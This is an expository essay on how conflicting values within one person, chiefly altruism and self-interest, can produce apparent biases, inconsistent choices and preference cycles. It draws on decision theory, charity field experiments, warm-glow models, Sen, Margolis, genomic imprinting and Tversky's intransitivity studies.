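# Conflicting values within a single agent, and the apparent biases they produce

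## Three ways to read an agent that contradicts itself

An agent has conflicting values when it cares about several things for their own sake, typically its own welfare and that of others, and cannot have all of them at once. Such an agent may choose one way today and the opposite way tomorrow. Observers often call this reversal a bias, and sometimes they are right, but it can also occur because the agent's values changed in between or because they never had a fixed order of priority. Decision theorists, economists, psychologists and philosophers have built rival models of all these cases.

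A woman gives 20 dollars to a charity collector at her front door. The next day she sees the same collector on the pavement and crosses the street to avoid him. Weeks later she tells a friend that she wishes she had given more.

First, she may have one stable set of values and something may distort how she acts on it. A bias, in this sense, is a systematic gap between what an agent chooses and what its own values, correctly applied, would recommend. The collector's presence may have pushed her into giving, or a reluctance to part with cash may have held her at 20 dollars when on reflection she would endorse 50. Second, her preference may have changed, so that she cared about the charity on the day of the visit, cared less by the next morning, and cared again by the time she spoke to her friend. Third, she may have plural values, with no distortion or change in preference. She would then care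 about the people the charity helps as well as her own money and peace of mind, with no fixed ranking or exchange rate that settles every clash between them.

Behavior like hers is common enough to measure. Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, stationed Salvation Army bell ringers at the entrances of a supermarket near Boston over four days in December 2009. When the ringers also said "please give today", giving rates and total donations rose by 45 to 69 percent over the silent condition. But when a speaking ringer stood at only one of the two main doors, nearly a third of the shoppers heading for that door used another entrance. The researchers acknowledge three limitations: they had overlooked shoppers' use of a side door, they had only 16 blocks of treatment time for 17,622 passings, and the original run had no ringer-free period. They also did not track individual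 shoppers, so the data show both giving and avoiding across the crowd but not whether any one shopper did both, as the woman does.

### What consistency requires

Whether she contradicts herself depends on what consistency means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. For example, she prefers giving 20 dollars to giving nothing. A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that the agent always picks the available outcome with the highest number. Giving might get 5 and not giving 3, but only the order of the numbers matters. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who cannot rank the extinction of the giant panda against the destruction of the pyramids, and would not call them equally bad, violates it. Transitivity requires that an agent who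 prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. A ranking has a utility function only if it is complete and transitive, and for a finite list of options those conditions are also enough.

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each improvement. She trades A for C, C for B, and B for A, and ends up 30 cents poorer with the stamp she started with.

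Completeness is harder to defend, and it matters more for the woman. A gap in a ranking differs from indifference. If one option comes with an extra dollar, an indifferent agent takes it, but an agent with a gap may still be unable to choose. Some gaps, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, only reflect a lack of thought, and reflection uncovers a ranking the agent already had. In other cases, several ways of completing the ranking are equally open to the agent, or the agent cannot compare the advantages at all. It makes sense to speak of plural values only where the woman has no single hidden ranking to discover.

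An observer, though, sees choices and has to work back to preferences. Suppose he has a record of the one option she picks from every possible menu over a finite list, which theorists call a single-valued choice function. When does one ranking account for the whole record? Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, state the standard answer: exactly when the option she picks from a menu is also her pick from every smaller menu that still contains it. Removing options she did not choose must never change her choice. (If she may pick several options at once, the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient, as Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, point out.)

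To prove this, first suppose she always takes the top option in one ranking. Removing lower options then does not change her choice. Conversely, suppose that removing options she did not choose never changes her choice, and rank x above y whenever she takes x from {x, y}. This ranking is complete because it orders every pair. It is also transitive. Suppose x ranks above y and y above z, and consider the menu {x, y, z}. She cannot take y, because she would then take y over x once z was removed. She cannot take z, because she would then take z over y once x was removed. So she takes x, and she still takes x when y is removed, which means x ranks above z. By the same argument, whatever she takes from a larger menu ranks above every other option on it.

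At the door, the woman could give or refuse the man to his face. On the street, she could also cross over. An observer who records only "give" and "keep the money" sees her choose differently between the same two options, and no ranking fits both choices. If crossing over counts as a separate option, the ranking "cross over, then give, then refuse" fits both days.

That leaves her remark to the friend, in which she ranked giving 50 dollars above giving 20. At the door she could have given 50 and chose to give 20. A choice function records only choices, so it leaves out the remark. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) separate the preferences that describe a person's choices from the mental preferences that reflect her well-being, and see no reason to assume that the two coincide. Their extreme case is someone whose choices are perfectly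 consistent because he reliably picks whatever makes him least happy.

Other behaviour fails the formal test outright. Kalai and colleagues describe a person who aims to be as moral as possible, but takes the best selfish option whenever the most moral one would cost her too much. If the woman follows this procedure with a limit of 100 dollars, she gives 20 dollars when the only alternative is giving nothing. When a suggested gift of 200 dollars is added, the most moral option is beyond her limit, so she switches to self-interest and gives nothing. This is a menu effect, in which adding or removing a third option changes the choice between two others. The inconsistency is real, and it comes from two values and a rule for switching between them.

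A small change to the procedure hides the second value. Suppose she follows the moral aim whenever the best gift on offer does enough good, and otherwise chooses what she likes best. A single ranking then fits all her choices, so their consistency does not show that she has only one value. Ferreira (2017), in *Conflicted Individuals*, argues more generally that when one preference would explain someone's behaviour, choice data alone cannot rule out that several preferences produced it.

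### Contradictions that dissolve on inspection

Some reversals only look inconsistent, because something other than the woman's values changed between the two occasions. The clearest case is new information. She may have read overnight that the charity wastes its money. Similarly, in an old example, a diner picks chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs, because a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook a steak.

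The same choice, including the choice to avoid being asked, can also take more money or effort in one situation than in another. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent collectors to 7,668 households around Chicago. Some households got a flyer a day ahead with the hour of the visit, and some got a flyer that also had a "do not disturb" box to tick. The plain flyer cut the share of households that opened the door by 9 percent and left giving unchanged. With the box, giving fell by 28 percent for a local children's hospital and by 40 percent for an unfamiliar charity from out of state. Giving could have fallen without any change in people's values, because the box made it easier to avoid the collector.

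An agent can also seem to contradict itself because of how the observer describes its options. The description must include "everything that matters to the agent", a phrase of the economist Kenneth Arrow that appears in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*; otherwise preferences will seem to shift with every change of context. The economist Amartya Sen gave the standard example of a guest who, out of politeness, never takes the largest slice of cake on the plate. She takes the middle slice when there are three and the smaller one when there are two. If the slices are described only by size, her choices violate the condition on removals, because taking away the largest slice flips her choice between the other two. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the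 chooser's objectives, values or norms. Similarly, giving to a man who asks face to face is a different option from giving unasked. The supermarket shoppers treated the two differently, since silent ringers had no discernible effect on which door people used.

### What redescription costs

Arrow's phrase doesn't limit how finely an option may be described. In the menu effect, the woman gives 20 dollars until someone suggests 200, and then gives nothing. Suppose we rename her options "20 dollars with no larger gift suggested" and "20 dollars with 200 suggested", and do the same for giving nothing. The two menus now have no option in common, so neither is a reduced version of the other, and the condition on removals holds vacuously, as Baccelli and Mongin observe of the polite guest. If each option's description includes the whole menu, any record of choices is consistent.

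Three options give four menus with a real choice, the three pairs and the full set. If an agent chooses once from each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible records of her behaviour. Only six of these fit a single ranking, one for each way of ordering the options, so an economist who assumes a ranking has ruled out the other 18 before seeing any data. With four options, only 24 of 20,736 possible records fit a ranking. If the description of an option can include the menu it came from, every record is admissible again, and the agent's choice from one menu is no longer evidence about her choice from another. The psychologist Amos Tversky complained in 1975 that without constraints on redescription "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". It is normatively empty because a rule of rationality that nobody can break gives no advice.

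Adding values to explain a contradiction is no safer than adding options. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings are enough to fit any behaviour over N options, provided the analyst may decide which ranking governs which menu. Two rankings are therefore enough for three options, so a story about the woman's generous and selfish sides, with no rule for when each takes over, fits all 24 possible records and so can't explain any of them. When there are many options, almost all conceivable behaviours need the full N − 1 rankings, so an account that fits the behaviour with only two values is informative.

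Philosophers have looked for a rule about which redescriptions are fair. John Broome would treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A rival rule, which Lara Buchak draws from the work of James Dreier, treats them as different only if the agent actually prefers one. Baccelli and Mongin lean towards the second rule, but warn that it is hard to find out what the agent distinguishes. Asking her may work in simple cases, and they doubt that experiments can do better. They may be right about feelings such as anticipated regret, but a spoken request is easier to test, because an experimenter can vary it while keeping almost everything else the same. Andreoni and colleagues used the same bell, kettle and cause with and without a spoken request, and the shoppers' behaviour changed. That is a good reason to include "asked aloud"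 in the description of the option. If they had labelled every choice with its own day, hour and door, no result could have counted against them.

### What hangs on the reading

Suppose the woman's sister wants to help her. If a bias is at work, the sister must know which act was the mistake before she can help correct it. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that most donors at the door gave more than they would have liked, and that half of them would rather have avoided the visit. Andreoni and colleagues likewise treat the spoken request as a cue that tempts people away from their own plans for giving. On these accounts the gift was the mistake, and the remedy is a box she can tick to decline visits. If her later remark is the better guide, the mistake was stopping at 20 dollars or crossing the street, and the remedy is a standing order at the bank. Choosing between them takes a normative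 assumption about what counts as her value or her mistake, which her observed behaviour alone cannot supply. DellaVigna and colleagues' estimates already contain such an assumption, because their model puts altruism and the discomfort of refusing into one stable utility function and so cannot represent a woman who has not settled what she wants.

If her preference changed, there is nothing to correct, because on each day she acted on the values she had that day. The sister must then decide whether to respect the wishes she had at the door, on the pavement or when talking to her friend, and it isn't obvious that the latest should take priority. Ferreira proposes using evidence other than choices to find out which preferences, and which changes of preference, people identify with. If the woman has plural values, the sister's position is even more awkward, because the woman holds both concerns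 now, and "correcting" one in favour of the other means taking sides in a conflict she has left open.

The readings also lead to different predictions about what she will do when the collector returns next month. If the pressure of the moment distorted her conduct, she should act on her settled view when she can answer a letter in her own time, and she should answer the next letter the same way. If her preferences have changed lastingly and she now cares more about the charity, she should give more at the door, in the street and by post. If she has two unranked values, she may well give at the door and cross the street again, and how the collector approaches her will predict her response better than what she did last time. However, a stable dislike of refusing people to their faces would produce the same alternation, so the alternation alone would not show that she has two unranked values.

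## Altruism and self-interest as one utility function or two aims

Caring about other people as well as oneself does not by itself make anyone inconsistent. Suppose the woman has 100 dollars to divide between herself and a family with no other income, and that her utility function is

U = 0.7 ln(kept) + 0.3 ln(given).

The natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as the sum inside it grows, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, whoever gets it. An extra dollar kept adds about 0.7/kept to her utility, and an extra dollar given adds about 0.3/given. When she has given only 10 dollars, the next one adds 0.03 if she gives it and less than 0.008 if she keeps it, so she gives more. At 50 dollars she has given too much, because the last dollar added about 0.006 as a gift and would have added 0.014 if she had kept it. The two values are equal, at 0.01, when she gives 30 dollars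 and keeps 70.

She will give 30 dollars every time she faces this choice. Her weighted sum is an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several values into one choice. It ranks all the possible splits in a single order, so she still gives 30 if someone removes the option of giving 50. She has two values, but they are not plural values in the sense used so far, because the function fixes an exchange rate between them at every point.

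Even so, she can look erratic. If a second collector for the same family rings an hour later, she refuses, because her 30 dollars have already made the two values equal. An observer who noted that she gave at two and refused at three would see an apparent reversal, even though her preferences had not changed.

### Does real generosity fit one function?

To test whether someone's giving fits a utility function, an experimenter has to vary the price of giving, because any single division of money is consistent with some utility function. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, did this with a dictator game, in which one person divides money between themselves and a passive recipient. Their 176 volunteers, all from economics courses, each made eight decisions, or eleven in the last of the five sessions. In each decision, a student divided 40 to 100 tokens with an anonymous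 partner. A token was worth one to four points, often more to one player than to the other, and a point was worth ten cents. In one decision, 40 tokens were worth three points each to the student and one point each to the partner, so every point given cost the student three. Another decision swapped these values. The experimenters then paid out one decision chosen at random.

Because the budgets overlap, a student's choices can contradict each other. If she picks division A when she could have afforded B, she reveals that she likes A at least as much as B, and such comparisons can form chains. Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if her choices rank A at or above B, directly or through a chain, she must not pick B from a budget on which she could have had A with money to spare. For budgets of this kind, choices obey GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function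 could have produced them.

Andreoni and Miller checked the choices of 176 students against three consistency axioms, and 18 students broke at least one. For 14 of the 18, an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed the conflict with the generalized axiom of revealed preference, and only three students had violations above the researchers' threshold for a serious one. Counting only these three as inconsistent, they report that over 98 percent of the students made choices that fit one utility function. The test was reasonably hard to pass by luck. When they simulated people who chose at random, 78 percent violated the axioms with eight budgets and 95 percent with eleven.

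The figure is lower if even slight violations count. Five of the 34 students who faced all eleven budgets violated GARP, so 85 percent had no violations. *Altruistic Preferences in the Dictator Game*, a replication in Japan with eleven games, found similar rates. With small stakes, 85 percent of 78 participants had no violations, and with large stakes, 81 percent of 58 had none. In each group, at least four in five participants were perfectly consistent across eleven decisions, and most of the others in the American sample came very close.

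The students' utility functions differed widely. Forty students (23 percent) kept everything, 25 (14 percent) always gave both sides equal payoffs, and 11 (6 percent) gave the tokens to whoever would earn more from them. The rest came close to one of these three patterns. The woman with the logarithmic utility function would pass 30 percent of her tokens at any price. When a passed token is worth more, she has more reason to pass tokens but needs to pass fewer, and in her function these two effects cancel exactly. The students, however, did respond to price, passing an average of 12.8 out of 40 tokens when a token was worth three times as much to the partner and 8.0 when it was worth a third as much.

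One result fits the idea of a single utility function less well. Andreoni and Miller asked the last group to set the value of tokens whose division was already fixed, so a student could reduce her partner's payoff only by reducing her own. Eight of the 34 students did this at least once, mostly when the partner would have received more than they would. For four of the eight, the combined choices no longer fit a utility function of the standard shape.

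The experiment also held constant much of what differed between the woman's front door and the pavement. The students sat in the same classroom for about an hour, nobody asked them for anything, and they could not avoid the decision. When the price of giving was one for one, they gave away 23 percent on average. Andreoni and Miller note that two other studies, with a stricter "double blind" procedure for anonymity, found averages of only 9 and 15 percent. They conclude that theories may need to include features of the setting as well as the final allocation of money. So a person may trade her own money against a stranger's at one steady rate in one setting and a different steady rate in another. Even when a single utility function fits someone's choices well, that doesn't show that only one value lies behind them, for the reason Ferreira gave.

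### A million apples and no oranges

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, has argued that most people's selfish and unselfish sides are not components of a utility function. A teacher in one of his stories explains that an agent whose utility function values an apple 1 percent more than an orange, given a million chances to choose between them, will take a million apples and no oranges. People don't treat their selfish and unselfish sides this way. Nobody can live on unselfish choices alone, however much more they value them, and a person who tries to will injure their selfish side.

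The claim about apples is true if utility is linear, meaning that every apple adds 1.01 and every orange adds 1 no matter how many the agent already has, so swapping an apple for an orange always loses 0.01. It is false for many other utility functions. For example, an agent with utility 1.01 ln(apples) + ln(oranges) values the next apple 1 percent more than the next orange whenever it holds equal numbers of both, but over a million choices it will take 502,488 apples and 497,512 oranges. The woman who gives 30 dollars out of 100 is an agent of this kind, and she has a utility function even though she divides the money between herself and someone else.

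A better version of the argument starts from the fact that diminishing returns need something that accumulates. If the agent eats each piece of fruit on a separate day and yesterday's apple doesn't affect today's appetite, it will take the apple every time. The first 30 dollars help a family with no other income more than the next 30 do, but a charity that spends millions does about as much good with the woman's hundredth dollar as with her first. If she cares only about the good done, the unselfish part of her utility is nearly linear in the amount she gives.

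Suppose her utility is 70 ln(kept) + given. With 100 dollars she keeps 70 and gives 30, as before. With 200 dollars she still keeps 70 and gives 130, so she would give away the whole of every pay rise. Hardly anyone does this, so Yudkowsky is right that something is missing from the simplest picture of an altruist. But the missing thing need not be a second agent. She might value her own giving as well as its results, or she might follow a rule that limits how much she owes.

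### Warm glow

Economists use "warm glow" for the satisfaction a person gets from the act of giving, separate from the good the gift does. James Andreoni built it into a model of charity around 1990. In his model, a donor's utility depends on her own consumption, the total the charity receives, and her own gift. The gift therefore counts twice, once for what it adds to the total and once because it is hers.

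The model's best-known prediction concerns crowding out, the fall in private giving when a government pays for the same cause. Say the woman is the only donor to a small charity and gives it 30 of her 100 dollars. The government now taxes her 10 dollars and passes them on to the charity. What she does next depends on why she was giving, and three illustrative utility functions, each of which makes her give 30 before the tax, give different answers:

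| Utility function | Her gift after the tax | The charity's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 ln(kept) + 0.3 ln(total) | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.7 ln(kept) + 0.2 ln(total) + 0.1 ln(own gift) | 22.9 | 32.9 |
| 0.7 ln(kept) + 0.3 ln(own gift) | 27.0 | 37.0 |

A donor keeps 70 dollars and gives 30 to a charity. The government then taxes her 10 dollars and gives the money to the same charity. If her only reason for giving is to raise the total the charity receives, she cuts her gift by the full 10 dollars, which restores the original split. If she also gets some warm glow from giving, the tax doesn't fully replace her gift, so she cuts it by only about 7 dollars and the charity ends up with more than before. If warm glow is her only reason for giving, she cuts her gift by 3 dollars, and only because the tax has made her poorer.

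In a 2008 study, Crumpler and Grossman fixed in advance how much a charity would receive, so every dollar a participant gave replaced a dollar from the experimenters. A pure altruist would have no reason to give anything, but participants still gave 20 percent of their money.

Warm glow also explains why a donor to a huge charity may stop at 30 dollars. The need is just as great after the gift, but the satisfaction of giving can fade after a modest sum and may have little to do with how much good the gift does. The model can't by itself explain a change of mind, because it adds a motive but keeps a single utility function. A warm-glow donor in the same situation therefore makes the same gift each time.

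### Sen's case against a single ranking

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen objected that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what he should do, and describe what he does. Sen wrote that a person could satisfy every consistency condition and still "be a bit of a fool" if he had no use for the distinctions between these four things.

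Sen distinguished two ways concern for others affects a choice, sympathy and commitment. Schmidtz (2008) quotes his example in *Reasons for Altruism*. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. With sympathy, the victim's suffering affects the person's own welfare, so helping the victim also relieves the helper. A person acting from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for herself.

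If a pill could remove all distress at other people's suffering, someone moved only by sympathy could take it and have no further reason to help. Someone moved by commitment would still have a reason, because she was never trying to relieve her own distress. The woman who crosses the street to avoid the collector is doing something close to taking the pill. If only the sight of him troubles her, avoiding him works as well as giving and costs less. But if she thinks she ought to support the charity, crossing the street achieves nothing, and she should still send a cheque.

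To make room for commitment, Sen proposed replacing the single ranking with "metarankings", or rankings of rankings. In the woman's case, the options might be to give 50 dollars, 20 dollars or nothing. If she considered only her own comfort, she might rank nothing first, then 20, then 50. Her conduct at the door fits a ranking with 20 first, then nothing, then 50. The ranking she thinks morally best might be 50, then 20, then nothing. Her metaranking might place the moral ranking first, the one she acts on second and the comfortable one last. Her remark to the friend then makes sense as a wish to be someone who acts on a different ranking.

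This gives her two aims but not yet a way to choose between them. A metaranking orders the rankings she might act on, but it doesn't determine which one she will act on at the door, so it predicts less than a weighted sum does. Some philosophers also doubt that explaining her choice requires more than one kind of preference. Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, agrees with Sen that a person's preferences are complex, incomplete and dependent on context, but he would keep one notion of preference and study the many factors that determine it. On his approach, the woman has one preference at the door, which sympathy, duty and thrift help explain.

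Schmidtz disputes a different part of Sen's account, the claim that sympathetic action is egoistic because it satisfies the agent's own preferences. He replies that a preference is egoistic because of its content, not because of who holds it. He also distinguishes concern, which is caring how life treats other people, from respect, which is limiting how one treats them oneself. Each can occur without the other. In his examples, Joe would never violate anyone's rights but doesn't care how anyone fares, while Jane wants to feed the poor and has no qualms about taking other people's money to do it. Concern can easily be added to a utility function as another term. But respect limits which actions are open to the agent at all, and a weighted sum represents that badly because a large enough gain in one term can outweigh any loss in another.

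### Margolis's fair share

In *Selfishness, Altruism, and Rationality*, Margolis (1984) gives a rule for choosing between self-interest and altruism. He imagines a person, Smith, as having two selves: S-Smith, who values only Smith's own welfare, and G-Smith, who values the group's welfare as Smith sees it. Each self is a subagent, meaning a part of an agent that is modelled as having its own utility function. Smith has to divide his resources between the two.

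Smith gives his next dollar to the group as long as its value to the group, divided by its value to him, exceeds the weight he puts on his selfish interests. That weight rises with the share of his resources he has already given, so he eventually stops giving.

As a hypothetical example of the rule, suppose Smith's income is 110 dollars, the weight is 1 + 10 × (given/kept), and a dollar is always worth twice as much to the group as to him, so the ratio stays at 2.

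| Given so far | Kept | Weight | Value ratio | Next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 1.00 | 2 | give |
| 5 | 105 | 1.48 | 2 | give |
| 9 | 101 | 1.89 | 2 | give |
| 10 | 100 | 2.00 | 2 | keep |

Smith gives 10 dollars and keeps 100. An agent that added up linear values would give away all 110, since a dollar does twice as much good elsewhere. Smith stops at 10 even though the value ratio has not changed, so the rule meets the stronger form of Yudkowsky's argument without assuming diminishing returns.

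Now a second collector arrives, for people just as needy as the first. The value ratio is still 2. But the weight is also 2, so Smith refuses. Had this collector come first, he would have received the 10 dollars and the other would have left with nothing. To anyone who compares only the two causes this looks arbitrary, even callous. Smith isn't comparing the causes, though. He has done his share. If the second cause were more urgent, with a ratio of 3, he would go on giving until he had parted with about 18 dollars in all. And if another 110 dollars came in and he counted both sums together, he would give a further 10. How often he gives therefore depends on the period over which he keeps his accounts, and for the rule to predict anything, someone has to fix that period in advance. (Psychologists study a similar pattern under the name of moral licensing, in which a good deed frees people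 to act selfishly afterwards.)

A sceptical economist could object that the two selves do no work here. With the value ratio fixed at 2, Smith's choices are exactly those of an agent that maximises the single utility function

U = (5/6) ln(kept) + (1/6) ln(kept + 12 × given),

which also leads to a gift of 10 dollars out of 110, and to the same share of any other income. In this case no record of how he divides his income could tell the two accounts apart.

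The two accounts can predict different choices once causes differ in how much good a dollar does. Suppose that on one evening Smith has 110 dollars and gives 10 at a ratio of 2, as before. On another evening he has only 105 dollars and gives 5, which a sponsor tops up so that each dollar does four times as much good as it would do him. Either way he has 100 dollars left and the group is better off by the same amount, since 10 × 2 and 5 × 4 are both 20. Then a collector comes by for a cause with a ratio of 1.8. Smith refuses on the first evening, when his weight is 2, but gives on the second, when it is 1.5. A utility function defined over what everyone ends up with can't produce both answers, because everyone has the same amount on both evenings when the collector arrives. It could produce both only if it also counted what Smith himself had given up, much as a warm-glow function does.

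Margolis knew that he was departing from the usual model here. *69. Selfishness, Altruism and Rationality, Part 2* (2010), a blog post on the book, lists the assumptions he finds implicit in standard rational choice theory. One is that an agent cares only about what goods people possess, not how they got them or what part he played. Another is that the agent has a single utility function, whereas Margolis gives him one for his own interests and one for society's.

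The same post reports Margolis's answer to what the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had called the paradox of "bifurcated man", the puzzle of how one person can be a hard-nosed profit maximiser in business and public-spirited in politics. Margolis points out that a producer in a competitive market can do little except sell what customers want, so his spending on the public good would achieve little. As a voter he is casual because one vote changes little. As a senior official he works hard for the public because his decisions affect many people and the value ratio is high. He follows the same rule in all three roles. The woman's alternation could have a similar source if the good she could do, or her sense of what she had already done, differed between the door and the street. That would not explain why she crossed over to avoid being asked, since someone satisfied that she has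 done her share can say so.

Smith's refusal of the second collector is consistent with his values if he endorses the idea of a fair share. It is a bias, a mistake by his own standards, if the weight is only a habit and on reflection he would want equal need to get equal treatment. Margolis gives an evolutionary reason for the weight. He argues that altruists who keep count of their past sacrifices are harder for selfish people to exploit than those who give without limit, so their altruism is more likely to last. This explanation doesn't settle whether Smith's refusal is a bias.

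### Why one organism might contain opposed aims

Margolis's argument explains why altruism might have a limit, but not why two parties within one person should set that limit when a single calculation could have set it with less internal conflict.

Schmidtz gives a non-biological reason for having both aims. He argues that a person who cares only about herself has little to live for, so self-interest gives her a reason to cultivate concern for others. This works only if the new concern becomes an end in itself, because helping others merely as a means to a fuller life doesn't give her anything further to live for. The concern can then conflict with the self-interest that led her to cultivate it. The argument explains how a reflective adult might come to have two aims and be glad of it, but it explains less about why the two should feel opposed.

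In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analyze decision-making systems mathematically and show that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible system can consist of "selfish" agents in conflict with one another, even though the whole system serves a single purpose. An animal that must both feed and avoid predators is a rough illustration. If no part of its brain can do the full calculation, one part that promotes only feeding and another that promotes only flight may together do better than any single part the brain could support. The result doesn't show that human altruism and self-interest are two such agents, but it does remove the objection that natural selection would have eliminated inner conflict as wasteful.

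In Livnat and Pippenger's analysis, the parts of an organism conflict but the organism has one purpose. The biologists William Hamilton, Robert Trivers and David Haig have suggested something more radical, that the conflict extends to the genes. Spurrett's *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?* sets out their case using an example of Haig's. Bob has a half-sister, Maddy, who has the same mother but a different father. A gene that Bob got from his mother has a one in two chance of being in Maddy as well. Biologists say that a gene "favours" an act if the act tends to increase the number of its copies, so Bob's maternal genes favour helping Maddy whenever her benefit is more than twice his cost. His paternal genes are not in Maddy, so they never favour helping her at a cost to him. If helping costs Bob 1 and brings Maddy 3, his maternal genes favour helping her and his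 paternal genes favour not helping her.

This would make no difference if all genes acted the same way whichever parent they came from. Most do, but some carry a chemical mark from the parent that changes how active they are in the child. Biologists call this genomic imprinting. In mice, only the copy inherited from the father is active for one growth-promoting gene, and only the copy from the mother is active for a gene that counteracts it. Their effects largely cancel out. Many imprinted genes are active in the brain. Hamilton thought such conflicts might explain why people can't always make sense of their own decisions, and Trivers has written that we "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self".

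Spurrett accepts the genetic claims but doubts the psychological ones. He first doubts that conflict between genes makes an agent inconsistent. Suppose that paternal genes push an infant to cry more, which gets it more milk and attention from its mother, and maternal genes push it to cry less. The infant still ends up with one definite tendency to cry. That tendency may differ from the one that would best serve the genome as a whole, but it doesn't conflict with itself, just as a mouse whose size results from opposing genetic effects still has one size. The same reasoning applies to the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 at the start of this section. Even if they resulted from a conflict between her mother's genes and her father's, the woman would still give 30 dollars out of every 100.

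He also doubts that imprinting could build subagents. An imprinted gene can strengthen or weaken a preference, or perhaps add or remove one, but none of these changes creates a subagent with its own interests. Opposed mechanisms don't prove opposed interests either. The body has separate sensors for too hot and too cold, but this doesn't mean that one part of a person wants to be too hot and another wants to be too cold.

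Spurrett finds a more modest idea plausible, that where the brain already divides its work between systems, imprinted genes might enlarge one at the expense of another. When researchers mixed cells with only paternal or only maternal genes into mouse embryos, the paternal cells contributed more to the hypothalamus and the maternal cells more to the cortex. Haig has speculated that a similar effect might help explain the old opposition of passion and reason. If he is right, the two systems would serve as proxies for the two sets of genes, whose rivalry would affect how strong each system became. But the genes would not have created either system, and whether the systems ever behave like opposing agents would depend on how the brain combines their contributions.

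## Values that vote or compromise

An agent whose values are individually consistent can still make inconsistent choices, depending on how it combines them. Suppose the woman has three job offers, P, Q and R. She cares about pay, the good a job does and living close to her family, and she scores each job from 1 to 3 on each, with 3 the best.

| Job | Pay | Good done | Closeness to family |
|---|---|---|---|
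| P | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| R | 1 | 3 | 2 |

She compares the jobs two at a time and takes the one that does better on more of the three values. P beats Q on pay and good done, Q beats R on pay and closeness, and R beats P on good done and closeness. So she prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, which violates transitivity. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in elections in the eighteenth century, with voters in place of values.

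She always ends up with the job that is offered last. If she hears about P and Q first, she keeps P and then drops it for R. If Q and R come first, she keeps Q and then drops it for P. If R and P come first, she keeps R and then drops it for Q. A friend watching this would probably conclude that she is biased towards whatever is new, but newness plays no part in her rule.

Each of the three values can rank three jobs in six ways, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, and majority voting produces a cycle like this in only 12 of them, or one in 18. Cycles should be more common when every option is strong on one value and weak on another, as P, Q and R are.

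### Choosing a marriage partner

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that people who judge by many criteria will sometimes have circular preferences, and that in many economic situations no utility function describes them even approximately. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first was the most intelligent and the plainest, the second the best-looking and the poorest, and the third the richest and the least intelligent. A student who chooses whichever partner is better on more criteria will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Seventeen of the 62 students (27 percent) did so.

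That share alone is weak evidence, because tossing a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a circle a quarter of the time. But coin tosses would split the circles evenly between two directions, while counting criteria produces only one of them. By chance, about eight of the 62 students would have gone round in that direction, so 17 is well above chance.

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) nevertheless listed May's experiment among those that had found no significant violation of transitivity. People don't always make the same choice twice, so a circle of preferences that appears once may be a slip. Tversky therefore counted someone as preferring one option to another only if they chose it more than half the time, and he looked for circles that persisted when the choices were repeated.

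### Two values and a threshold

Two values are enough to produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose the woman is dividing money with a stranger, and write each option as her own payoff followed by the stranger's. She follows the rule "take the kinder option unless it costs me more than 1", which most people would find decent, even generous. She takes (9, 3) over (10, 0) and (8, 6) over (9, 3), because each choice costs her only 1. But she takes (10, 0) over (8, 6), because the kinder option would cost her 2, and this completes the cycle.

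The rule has the form that Tversky studied. In one of his illustrations, an employer cares far more about applicants' intelligence than their experience, but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by 3 points or less, he chooses the more experienced one. Otherwise he chooses the one with the higher score. In a chain of applicants, each slightly brighter and slightly less experienced than the one before, he can prefer each applicant to the next and still prefer the last to the first.

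A series of small choices can lead people to an outcome they would have rejected at the start. Tversky describes a car buyer who means to spend $2,089 on the basic model. He adds power steering because the extra cost seems negligible next to the price of the car, then a radio for $47, then power brakes for $64, and ends up with a car that costs $2,593. He may now prefer the basic model, since he would never have paid $504 for all the extras together.

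Tversky tested for such circles in the laboratory with five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step lowered the prize by 25 cents and slightly improved the odds. He showed the odds only as a black sector on a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices suggested a threshold. Each of the eight chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. Six violated transitivity by his definition, five of them by a statistically significant margin. One student chose the gamble with the bigger prize in 75 to 85 percent of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15 percent of the time.

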